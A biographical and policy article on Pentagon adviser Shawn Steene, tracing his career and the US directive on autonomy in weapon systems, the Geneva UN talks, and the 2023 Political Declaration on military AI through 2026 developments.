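# Shawn Steene, Pentagon policy official on autonomy in weapon systems

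## Steene's career in the Office of the Secretary of Defense

Shawn Steene is an American civil servant who has advised the Pentagon's civilian policy branch on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. His service in the Office of the Secretary of Defense goes back to 2000, according to *Shawn Steene*, an undated contributor profile on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at the US Army's academy at West Point. He is known outside the Pentagon for working on this subject while the United States defended its policy at the United Nations and then reissued it in January 2023. He also helped develop the non-binding guidelines on military artificial intelligence that the United States launched in February 2023, according to Steene and Jenks's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*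 (2023).

### OSD Policy and Directive 3000.09

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (OSD Policy) advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy, relations with other countries, and what the armed forces may and should do. Some of its offices are regional, and others are functional, meaning that they cover a subject. The Department of Defense lists deputy assistant secretaries for African affairs, Europe and NATO, and the Middle East, and others for nuclear policy, space and missile defence, and special operations. Steene has worked on both regional and functional portfolios, according to his profile, which does not name the regions.

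Steene is a career civil servant, so he would normally keep his job when the White House changes hands, while political appointees leave with their administration. Appointees authorized both versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under Joe Biden, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Steene was in government for both, serving under five presidents from 2000 to at least November 2023, the last month for which a dated page gives his job. Career advisers prepare and explain the policy that appointees decide, so a position Steene put forward in an official capacity was the government's.

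A Department of Defense (DoD) directive is a standing document in which the department's leaders set policy and assign responsibilities. It binds the armed services and the Pentagon's own offices. Because it is not a law, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The department requires its offices to reissue and update directives within set periods.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It covered both crewed and uncrewed weapons but exempted cyber weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or groups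 of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials had to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service lists the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one other under secretary among the reviewers. Weapons also had to leave their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a requirement at issue in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

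OSD Policy is thus responsible for the text, and its head takes part in the reviews. An adviser whose portfolio includes autonomous weapons works close to both, although Steene's biographical notes do not mention whether he prepared any review. Paul Scharre, later a vice president of the think tank CNAS, led the working group that drafted the original text, according to the introduction to his *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

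### From space policy to force planning

Steene's only earlier post with a published description was in OSD Space Policy. The description comes from the biographical note to *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy*, an episode released on 18 February 2021 by The Convergence, a US Army podcast on future warfare. He covered "space support": launches, satellite control, orbital debris reduction, and rendezvous and proximity operations, in which one spacecraft manoeuvres close to another. He also covered strategic stability, the problem of keeping rival powers from having a reason to strike first.

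His portfolio there also included all of the department's space-related issuances: directives, instructions that fill in their detail, and temporary memoranda that stand in for a directive until the department can issue one. So Steene had experience with several types of Pentagon policy documents before he took on the policy for autonomous weapons, and that experience was more obviously relevant to his later work than a background in satellites.

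Steene went from Space Policy to an office called OSD Strategy & Force Development, according to the podcast note, which gives no dates for the space job. His first dated title comes from the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019), which lists him as "Senior Force Planner" in the Department of Defense. That title fits Strategy & Force Development much better than Space Policy, so he had probably left the space job by the spring of 2019.

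Force planning means estimating what size and mix of forces a country needs to carry out its strategy. Force development means working out which weapons, technologies and ways of fighting those forces should acquire over the coming years. For example, a force planner might ask how many air-defence batteries the country would need if two wars broke out at once, while a force developer might ask whether lasers should replace some of those batteries, and by when. Autonomous weapons involve both kinds of work, but mostly force development, because a rule about what the military may build limits what its future forces can contain.

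### The Geneva talks of 2019

Steene's clearest diplomatic role appears in the United Nations list for two sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts, held in Geneva on 25–29 March and 20–21 August 2019. The group discusses new technologies for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers.

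Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons under that treaty since 2014 and had set up the expert group in 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). The campaign, a coalition of organisations that wants new law against such weapons, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. The term "experts" is used loosely, since the 2019 attendance list consists largely of ambassadors, foreign-ministry lawyers, military officers and defence officials. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross also attended.

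Josh Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, headed the American delegation. His two alternates were Charles Trumbull, another State Department lawyer, and Steene. The list has fourteen Americans, five of them from the Defense Department, and two of those five were lawyers. Steene was the only one of the top three from the Pentagon and the only one without a legal title. Presumably he was there to represent the Pentagon on weapons policy while the State Department's lawyers handled the treaty. The list separates heads of delegation by session for some countries but not for the United States, so he may have attended one session or both.

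The best guide to the American position in 2019 is the position the government took before and after, since a list of names does not show what anyone argued. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that at a meeting in April 2018 the United States, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law on fully autonomous weapons. About two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need to conclude new law at that time. The campaign concluded from the same meeting that there was wide agreement on an urgent need to negotiate.

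Nearly five years later, the American position had not changed. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that the time was still not right to begin negotiating a binding treaty, and that members of the group still seemed to disagree on basic matters. The trade publication also reported the fear behind this position, that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would do nothing about faulty algorithms in military systems other than weapons. The earlier statement came under Donald Trump and the later one under Joe Biden, so a different position in 2019 would be surprising.

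In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. In a question to the State Department (2023), a reporter summarized them as emphasizing that humans remain responsible and accountable through a chain of command, and that weapons must comply with existing international law throughout their life cycle. The principles suited a government that thought existing law was sufficient, because they restated duties that states already had and committed nobody to negotiate a treaty. They fell well short of what the campaigners wanted.

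The group has not settled the matter since. It met again for ten days in 2025 under a mandate from the treaty's members to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations. That wording leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The mandate also calls for consensus, which gives a state that opposes a treaty considerable power to delay one.

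### Emerging technologies and emerging capabilities

By February 2021, according to the podcast note, Steene had become Senior Force Developer for Emerging Technologies. If the United Nations list was up to date, he took the title between August 2019 and February 2021. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy*, a Naval Postgraduate School notice of a talk by Steene, gives him the same title but no date. He covered emerging technologies and science and technology generally, including policy on autonomous weapon systems and on directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves instead of projectiles.

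Steene's title next changed after a reorganisation. In April 2022 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, joined the department to work on emerging capabilities policy. He became director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, inside OSD Policy, and Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* reported him in that role at a panel discussion in Washington. The office dealt with artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy and similar technologies, which Steene had been handling from the force development side.

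Horowitz moved up to a new position, Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities, which merged two separate offices. CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, the transcript of a public conversation with him at the Washington think tank, describes the merger. For someone with Steene's portfolio, this put the study of future forces and the policy on new weapons back under one official.

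On 13 November 2023 Steene was Senior Policy Advisor for Autonomous Weapons Policy and Directed-Energy Weapons Policy, according to the author's note in his article with Jenks. The podcast had singled out the same two subjects from his portfolio in 2021. His title had changed from "force developer" to "policy advisor", but the core of his work had stayed the same. The change does not prove that he was promoted, and it may reflect the reorganization of offices around him more than any new duty.

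The remaining title, "a senior policy advisor for emerging capabilities", is the hardest to date. It comes from his Articles of War profile. The same blog published the 2023 article, so the profile may be a shorter description of the job he held that November. The wording suggests a date after Horowitz's arrival in 2022, when "emerging capabilities" became part of an office's name. It does not show whether Steene worked in that office before the merger, in the combined office after it, or in both.

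### Steene's status after November 2023

The author's note of 13 November 2023 is the last dated page showing Steene in the job, so it is unconfirmed whether he still works in OSD Policy in December 2026. The undated profile uses the present tense, but it may not have been updated for years. The lack of a later notice is weak evidence that he has left, because the Pentagon does not usually announce when career advisers move. The department's published roster of OSD Policy lists officials at the level of deputy assistant secretary, the rank Horowitz held.

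The offices have kept changing. The department adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025, and the website menu on the page for the Department of Defense's *Defense Policy Board Meeting Minutes Archive* now uses the new initials. The menu lists an office of Strategy and Force Development under the official for strategy, plans and forces. Steene had joined an office of the same name by early 2021.

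Pentagon policy in Steene's field is also changing. According to Human Rights Watch, a January 2026 Pentagon memo on artificial intelligence apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that by June the department was rapidly revising its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, and that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was pressing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain how it would limit unintended harm to Americans and allies. The last dated record of Steene's job was by June more than two and a half years old.

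## Steene's part in the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Steene was managing Directive 3000.09 by July 2018 and was still the Pentagon's adviser on autonomous weapons policy almost ten months after the department replaced the text in January 2023. He very probably worked on the new version, but it is much less certain that he led the work. His published biographical notes do not credit him with it, and the accounts that name anyone name Michael Horowitz, then director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

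### Why the Pentagon rewrote the directive

The rewrite was due anyway, because the department must update, cancel or renew each of its directives every ten years, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The first version was dated 21 November 2012, and its replacement came about two months after the tenth anniversary.

Some outsiders mistook the 2012 text's limited lifespan for a sign that the department was only stalling its pursuit of "killer robots", although every directive had the same limit. The policy added a review for weapons above a certain level of autonomy, but Lawfare reports that its scope and purpose were unclear to the people inside the Pentagon who had to apply it. Scharre, who led the drafting group in 2012, concedes that a military office with a new weapon could not tell from the old text how to start a review, or even whom to ask whether the weapon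 needed one.

News of the revision came out in May 2022, about a month after Horowitz joined the department. He said in an interview at the time that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). This suggested that the department would amend the existing policy rather than replace it, and it did. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on a Defense Department website, Garamone (2023) reported that the core was unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and in the security environment.

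One reason for the rewrite was that the department's structure had changed. In 2018 it split the job of the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics in two, so the 2012 text assigned part of every senior review to a post that no longer existed. The text also had no role for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, a post the department created in 2022. Technology had changed too. Scharre points out that the boom in deep learning began in 2012, the year the original directive was issued. Deep learning systems learn their behaviour from data, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular result.

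Deputy Secretary Hicks approved the new version on 25 January 2023. In a statement quoted by Edwards (2023), she gave "the dramatic advances in technology happening all around us" as the first reason for it.

### How the department drafts a directive

At the Pentagon, an "action officer" is the person who guides a piece of work through the department's offices. For a directive, the action officer typically writes the draft or assembles it from other people's contributions, circulates it to the offices it affects, and works through their comments. An office that objects to a paragraph can withhold its agreement and propose other wording. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to their superiors.

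The Department of Defense guide *Processing DoD Issuances* places approval and publication in the fifth stage. Before that, the general counsel's office reviews the draft for legal sufficiency, the draft then goes through a security review, and the responsible office prepares a final package for signature. The secretary or deputy secretary must sign some issuances, while more junior appointees can approve others.

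An action officer can therefore greatly influence wording without having the power to decide policy. For example, the new version kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre says changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. An action officer might have drafted an alternative, but political appointees would have had to choose it.

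### Who did the work

The directive's cover page lists OSD Policy as the originating office and Hicks as the approving official, but it doesn't name a drafter. Under the directive, the armed services must send requests for senior review to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Horowitz held that post, which suggests that his office was responsible for the text.

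In 2022 CSIS identified Horowitz as the official responsible for "shepherding" the policy. Four years later ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the page for a podcast interview with him, credited him in its subtitle as the man "who wrote Directive 3000.09" but described him in its introduction as "overseeing the office that rewrote" it. The introduction is the better guide, because the director of an office normally decides the approach, settles disputes and defends the result. He may have drafted passages himself. He certainly did the public explaining, for instance at a discussion on 22 February 2023 described on the Institute for Security and Technology's event page, *Under Control* (2023).

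Steene's biographical notes are less informative. The one on Articles of War gives his job title and his service since 2000 but does not mention the directive. The notes for his appearance on The Convergence date from February 2021, the year before the rewrite became public, so they are too early to record who led it. The Naval Postgraduate School notice lists him only as the presenter of a talk on American policy for autonomous weapons.

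This silence is only weak evidence against his role in the rewrite. Contributor notes are short, and serving officials have reason not to claim credit for a document that a political superior signed. Scharre's role in the 2012 directive is well known partly because he later joined a think tank whose publications mention it.

The idea that Steene was the main drafter is an inference from his portfolio. He was managing the old directive in 2018, covered autonomous weapons policy in 2021, and had handled directives and similar documents in his earlier space job. The person who manages a directive is the natural choice to draft its replacement. The timing is also consistent with this. Horowitz was discussing the revision within about a month of arriving, and staff had known about the deadline for years, so career officials had probably begun before he arrived.

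Steene worked in Strategy and Force Development in early 2021, but no published source shows which office he was in during 2022, before the merger. If he was still on the force development side, he was outside the office that ChinaTalk credits with the rewrite, and he may have contributed as an expert from a neighboring office.

It is plausible but unconfirmed that Steene led the drafting. Saying he led the rewrite would be misleading if it meant that he decided the policy, since Horowitz directed the effort and Hicks approved the result.

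### What changed from 2012

The definition of an autonomous weapon stayed essentially the same, except that "operator" replaced "human". Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target groups" the most significant clarification in the document. The 2012 text let semi-autonomous weapons attack such groups if an operator chose them, but never defined the term. The 2023 text limits it to a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a whole model of tank. Without that limit, an operator could in principle "select" every tank of one type in a country, and the developer could call the weapon semi-autonomous and avoid review.

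Several other changes, drawn from the two texts and Scharre's comparison of them, are easier to see side by side.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Standard for testing and training | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Under secretary who joins the policy chief in the review | Acquisition, technology and logistics, at both reviews | Research and engineering before development; acquisition and sustainment before fielding |
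| Where to send a request | Not specified | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| Who may request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four senior officials |

The geographic limit tightens the policy by ruling out a weapon that could roam anywhere in search of targets, but other changes loosen it. As Scharre notes, "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than "ensure". A new definition of failure also softens the policy, because minimising failures now means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This wording may be more honest, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

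The new version also applies the department's 2020 AI ethical principles to weapons. Under these principles, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a weapon, "governable" means that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel must understand how the system works and be able to audit it, a requirement that is hard to meet with deep learning.

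Two additions deal with the confusion inside the Pentagon. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff, advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and supports the officials who decide. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that programmes document any finding that a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to a box that officials have to tick, so that no weapon goes without review because nobody thought to check.

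### A ship's gun and a hunting munition

A full-page flowchart, also new, takes officials through the decision. For example, the Navy might want a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed destroyer. A sailor switches the gun on, watches it and can stop it, but it selects and fires at each missile without further input from her. It is an autonomous weapon under the definition, but it needs no senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, provided the targets are objects. The gun still has to pass testing, a legal review and the ordinary procurement process.

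The same gun would lose the exemption if the Navy intended it to fire at people. Otherwise, it would stay exempt even if it were mounted on an uncrewed boat to defend the boat, which the 2012 directive would not have allowed without review. Scharre found it odd that the exemption is wider for uncrewed craft than for crewed ones in one respect, since it lacks the condition about fast or overwhelming attacks.

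Suppose the Army wants a munition that flies to a marked area, searches for one model of enemy tank and destroys the first it finds. None of the exemptions applies, because nobody has selected that tank or its formation and the weapon is not defending anything. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the munition will stay within its intended time and area, and that it accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. Before the Army can field it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it in a second review. By then, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

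A version that could attack only a tank column chosen by an operator would be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. But if the software also included the hunting mode, the whole weapon would need review, even if the Army expected to use that mode rarely. After approval, the weapon would have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment changed substantially.

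For a major programme, "formal development" starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering work, so laboratory research and early prototypes can go ahead without senior approval.

### Criticism of the 2023 version

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but still banned nothing. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) cited experts who read the clearer process as permission to proceed. That reading is partly right, because a developer who knows which office to approach and what evidence to bring is more likely to propose an autonomous weapon than one who suspects the rules forbid it.

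Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, wanted firmer limits and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and restrict the use of waivers. They also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations. They called for national law and a treaty.

The objection to waivers has merit. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the text neither defines such a need nor sets an end date for waivers. Under the 2023 wording, a single senior official can request one. The waiver covers only the senior review, however, so the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. The directive requires internal records but does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or the number of waivers,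 so an outsider cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

The complaint about the CIA is correct, but OSD Policy could not have addressed it in a Defense Department directive. A rule for the whole government would have to come from the president or Congress.

The Pentagon does not seem to have answered these points one by one. Its general position, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the directive was released, is that the directive sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and does not prohibit any particular system. Human Rights Watch objected to that lack of a prohibition.

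### The directive in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 directive was still the department's core policy on autonomous weapons in mid-2026, although the Pentagon's leaders had by then signalled a different attitude. The January 2026 memo on AI did not cancel the directive, but apparently omitted the requirement for human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch. On 27 February the department rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its products, including a ban on their use in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch saw this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

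On 5 June, the president directly ordered a change to the directive. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. A ten-year cycle had prompted the 2023 rewrite, so annual reviews would mean much more work for whoever manages the text.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried by the short deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Besides raising the usual concern about civilian deaths, he argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American bases or overflights. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, covering friendly fire, enemy manipulation, the protection of civilians and whether allies had been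 briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory.

Meanwhile, a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The update to Directive 3000.09 was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for revising the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

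The president's deadline fell on 3 September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the department met it, and no new version of the directive is publicly known as of early December. The department has continued to reorganise. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that it was setting deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

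## What Steene has said and written in public

Steene has made at least five public statements: an interview in 2018, three appearances in early 2021 and an article, written with a co-author, in November 2023. The others were talks and interviews, which his hosts summarised briefly or not at all. None of the summaries includes a personal opinion distinct from government policy, and in almost everything on record he explains or defends the Pentagon's rules.

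### An interview in 2018

Steene's earliest known interview is *Terminator or Data*, an episode of a podcast about artificial intelligence. CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US Navy, released it on 20 July. The interviewer, Larry Lewis, ran CNA's centre for autonomy and AI and had also worked on reducing civilian casualties. When the episode came out, eight months before the Geneva session of March 2019, Steene was already a member of the American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

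The title refers to Skynet, the military network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, and Data, a loyal android officer in Star Trek. Steene and Lewis discussed how future AI might look more like Data. They also talked about what Directive 3000.09 actually means and about misconceptions that come up in the UN talks, which CNA does not list in its summary.

The comparison with Data addresses the fear that a weapon will turn on its owners, but not the more ordinary worry that it will work as designed and still kill the wrong people. Its software might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, or its users might send it somewhere its makers never tested it. The directive that Steene managed is largely about preventing such accidents.

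### Three appearances in early 2021

Steene next appeared in a webinar on ethics and policy for autonomy on the battlefield, run by Mad Scientist, a US Army programme on future warfare. The other speakers were Philip Root and Alka Patel, who worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The programme's file list dates the event 9 January 2021, but 9 February is more likely, because the organisers posted the speakers' biographies on 1 February and the video on 10 February, and they had posted the videos of three earlier webinars within a day of each event. The list does not describe Steene's argument.

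The fullest account of his views before 2023 comes from a 52-minute interview with him and Michael Meier, which the same programme's podcast, The Convergence, released on 18 February. Meier advised the Army's top lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, on the law of war, and checked whether each new weapon the Army proposed met the country's obligations under international law. The Army published six "key insights" from the conversation without saying which guest made which point. Given their jobs, Meier probably made the legal points and Steene the points about Pentagon directives.

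According to the published points, no law specifically prohibited autonomous weapons, but the ordinary rules of war applied to them. A weapon would have to be able to distinguish appropriate targets from non-combatants, its attacks would have to be proportionate, and there would have to be feasible precautions to protect civilians. Operators and supervisors would be responsible for what it did. The government makes a similar argument against a new treaty, that existing law is sufficient, but the points do not mention calls for a ban.

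A less familiar argument, according to The Convergence, is that the Pentagon's directives on autonomy are deliberately "not threat informed", meaning that the rules do not depend on what an enemy is building. This is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". If the standards did depend on the threat and a rival fielded drones that attacked without supervision, the Pentagon could cite those drones as a reason to supervise its own less closely, and the rival could then cite the American ones. Under fixed standards, a weapon has to qualify on its own performance. The weak point is the waiver for "urgent military need", since a rival's new weapon is an obvious source of such a need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the waiver.

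The Army's summary connects the same approach to human judgment. The directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgment rather than a fixed amount, so what counts as appropriate can change with technology, supposedly without sacrificing core ethical principles. That flexibility is useful in a policy that has to cover many kinds of weapon, but it also means officials in a hurry could accept less human involvement and still call it appropriate.

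The guests said that lethal autonomous systems would at first have to far exceed a "better than human" standard. For example, if soldiers misidentified one target in fifty, a machine that misidentified one in sixty would not be good enough. Officials might revisit the standard as trust grew, and younger people might trust advanced machines more readily. This part of the argument is weaker, because trust in a machine can rise without the machine becoming more accurate. Steene and Jenks warned against such over-trust two years later. According to the summary, the priority for the time being was to team people with machines, which favoured semi-autonomous weapons. Experience with those might later make people readier to trust fully autonomous ones.

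The podcast's published points also mention, correctly, that the directives provide for case-by-case reviews of systems with autonomous capabilities. But according to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, December 2021), a CNA study for the Navy, said that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that would require one. So while Steene was explaining the policy to these audiences, the Pentagon had apparently never used its main safeguard. The armed services may not have been proposing such weapons, or they may not have known how to start a review, a problem Scharre described later. When civil-society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the process, a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual systems.

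Steene probably recorded his talk for the Naval Postgraduate School in the last week of February 2021. The school announced the talk the same day, a week before a meeting on policy and ethics for intelligent autonomous systems. Stumborg and colleagues date the meeting's keynote, by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, to 4 March. According to the school, the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the meeting, and the nearly 25 speakers came from the armed services, universities and research centres. Lewis and Patel were among them, so Steene's audience included people he had already shared a programme with.

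The title of his talk, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy for U.S. Government and the Department of Defense*, suggests that he explained official policy. The school's notice includes no summary of the talk, and what he said there about human judgment, the senior review or a ban is unconfirmed.

Work's keynote is one example of how people in this field answered calls for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to outlaw weapons that "would decide who lives and dies" without further human intervention. Work said that "no sane commander" would use such a system, and Stumborg and colleagues knew of no American system, existing or contemplated, that fitted the description. This only partly answers the campaign, because weapons that meet the Pentagon's own definition also need no further intervention after activation, and the directive explains how to get them approved. Part of the disagreement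 is therefore about whether the person who activates the weapon has decided who will die.

### The article on the Political Declaration

Steene's only known article appeared on the Articles of War blog in November 2023. His co-author, Chris Jenks, was the senior law-of-war adviser to the Army's Judge Advocate General and a law professor in Dallas. The article is about the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had launched at a summit in The Hague on 16 February that year.

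Steene and Jenks say that Steene was involved in developing the Declaration and Jenks was not. They do not describe what Steene did, and they credit a number of civilians and military officers in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners, so the article is not evidence that he was the main author. They also say that their goal is to promote the Declaration.

Much of the article is official language. Steene and Jenks reprint the whole Declaration, quote from an American fact sheet, and add their own comments after each paragraph. They do not indicate which of them wrote which comments. A government that endorses the Declaration does not have to accept their interpretation.

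The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long. It has an introduction, ten measures lettered A to J, and six commitments by the endorsing states. These include carrying out the measures, publicly announcing their commitment and continuing to discuss the subject. The text does not change the states' existing legal obligations or add new ones.

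### How Steene and Jenks interpret the measures

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities". The term covers weapons, but also software that helps commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks insist that it is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. The Declaration is therefore much broader than Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons. Steene and Jenks describe AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum.

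Under Measure B of the Declaration, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful. Steene and Jenks add training and ways to report violations as examples. They also read the measure to mean that states should consider using AI to protect civilians beyond what the law requires.

Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks say this oversight must go beyond the officials' general supervision of a defence ministry, and they give the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example. They point out that the measure does not cover use, which they assign to the measures on legal compliance, care and training. So if a general approved a weapon for the desert and a commander later wanted to use it in a city, Measure C would not clearly require another senior review, though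 the American directive might if the change was substantial.

Measure D, on bias, follows one of the Pentagon's own AI principles and closely resembles a NATO one. It says states should take steps to "minimize unintended bias", and Steene and Jenks defend both qualifying words. They explain that the standard is "minimize" because nobody could completely eliminate unintended bias. They think "unintended" is necessary because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army short of air-defence officers or linguists might want its promotion software to favour them. That example is reasonable, but the wording also leaves out harmful bias that a government intends. A state that deliberately built ethnic discrimination into its software would not violate Measure D, although it might well break other law.

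Steene and Jenks take a narrow view of transparency. Measure F requires the methods, data sources and documentation behind a system to be open to "relevant defense personnel", and they say it does not require a state to let outsiders understand or audit them. Secrecy has a military purpose, since an enemy who knew how a system had learned to recognise tanks could disguise its own better. On their reading, though, the relatives of someone killed by mistake could not use Measure F to find out why. Stumborg and colleagues had recommended more openness in 2021, urging the Pentagon to publish as much of its list of risks as possible, partly to win public trust and attract allies.

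The training in Measure G is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Steene and Jenks want operators and commanders to know a system's limits well enough to judge whether it suits the situation. Such training can help, but an operator who has thirty seconds to accept or reject a target may not have time to apply it.

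Steene and Jenks argue that the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the tests and the stronger the safeguards should be. A payroll program might need a way to correct mistakes, while a missile would need far more. Under Measure H, a system should have a well-defined use, which also makes it easier to test. Systems that continue to learn after deployment need extra checks in case their safety features deteriorate. One safeguard Steene and Jenks cite is the automatic system on space rockets that monitors the rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, because it can react faster than a person. That example may have come from Steene, who had covered launches in his space policy job.

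### Whether the Declaration constrains anyone

A government gives up very little by endorsing the Declaration. Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which each state interprets for itself. The Declaration has no inspectors and no penalties. States promise to release only "appropriate" information about how they are implementing it.

In the Navy-sponsored study, Stumborg and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's own approach, saying they thought ethical principles for AI risked being "subjectively defined and thus unactionable". They collected 4,641 possible risks from almost 200 documents and reduced them to 565 questions, most of them yes-or-no, which are more specific than anything in the Declaration. They intended the questions for engineers to turn into contract requirements and for commanders to use as a checklist before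 a mission.

Steene and Jenks answer that the Declaration is "an important first step, but still only a first step". Endorsing states would start meeting in early 2024 to share best practices and lessons, and could later refine the measures or add to them. They also emphasise that endorsing the Declaration requires work, because governments are supposed to make their armed forces put the measures into practice.

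Flexible wording has some merit in a text that covers both payroll and missiles, since a single fixed standard would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the drafters could have avoided that problem by writing firmer rules for weapons alone. The "first step" argument also depends on further steps, and it is unconfirmed whether the endorsing states have since tightened any of the measures. The Declaration's most solid achievement may be giving governments with no policy on military AI a list to start from.

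### The Declaration's standing in 2026

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Later that month, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article by Vergun for the Pentagon's news service, put the number at 47. The number as of December 2026 is unconfirmed.

The summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague, produce their own documents, and support for those has fallen. More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 the second's. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 behind the document from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026. The United States and China opted out in Spain, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates said that tensions between the United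 States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The US decision suggests that Washington had become less interested in such statements than it was in 2023, though it did not withdraw the United States from the Political Declaration.

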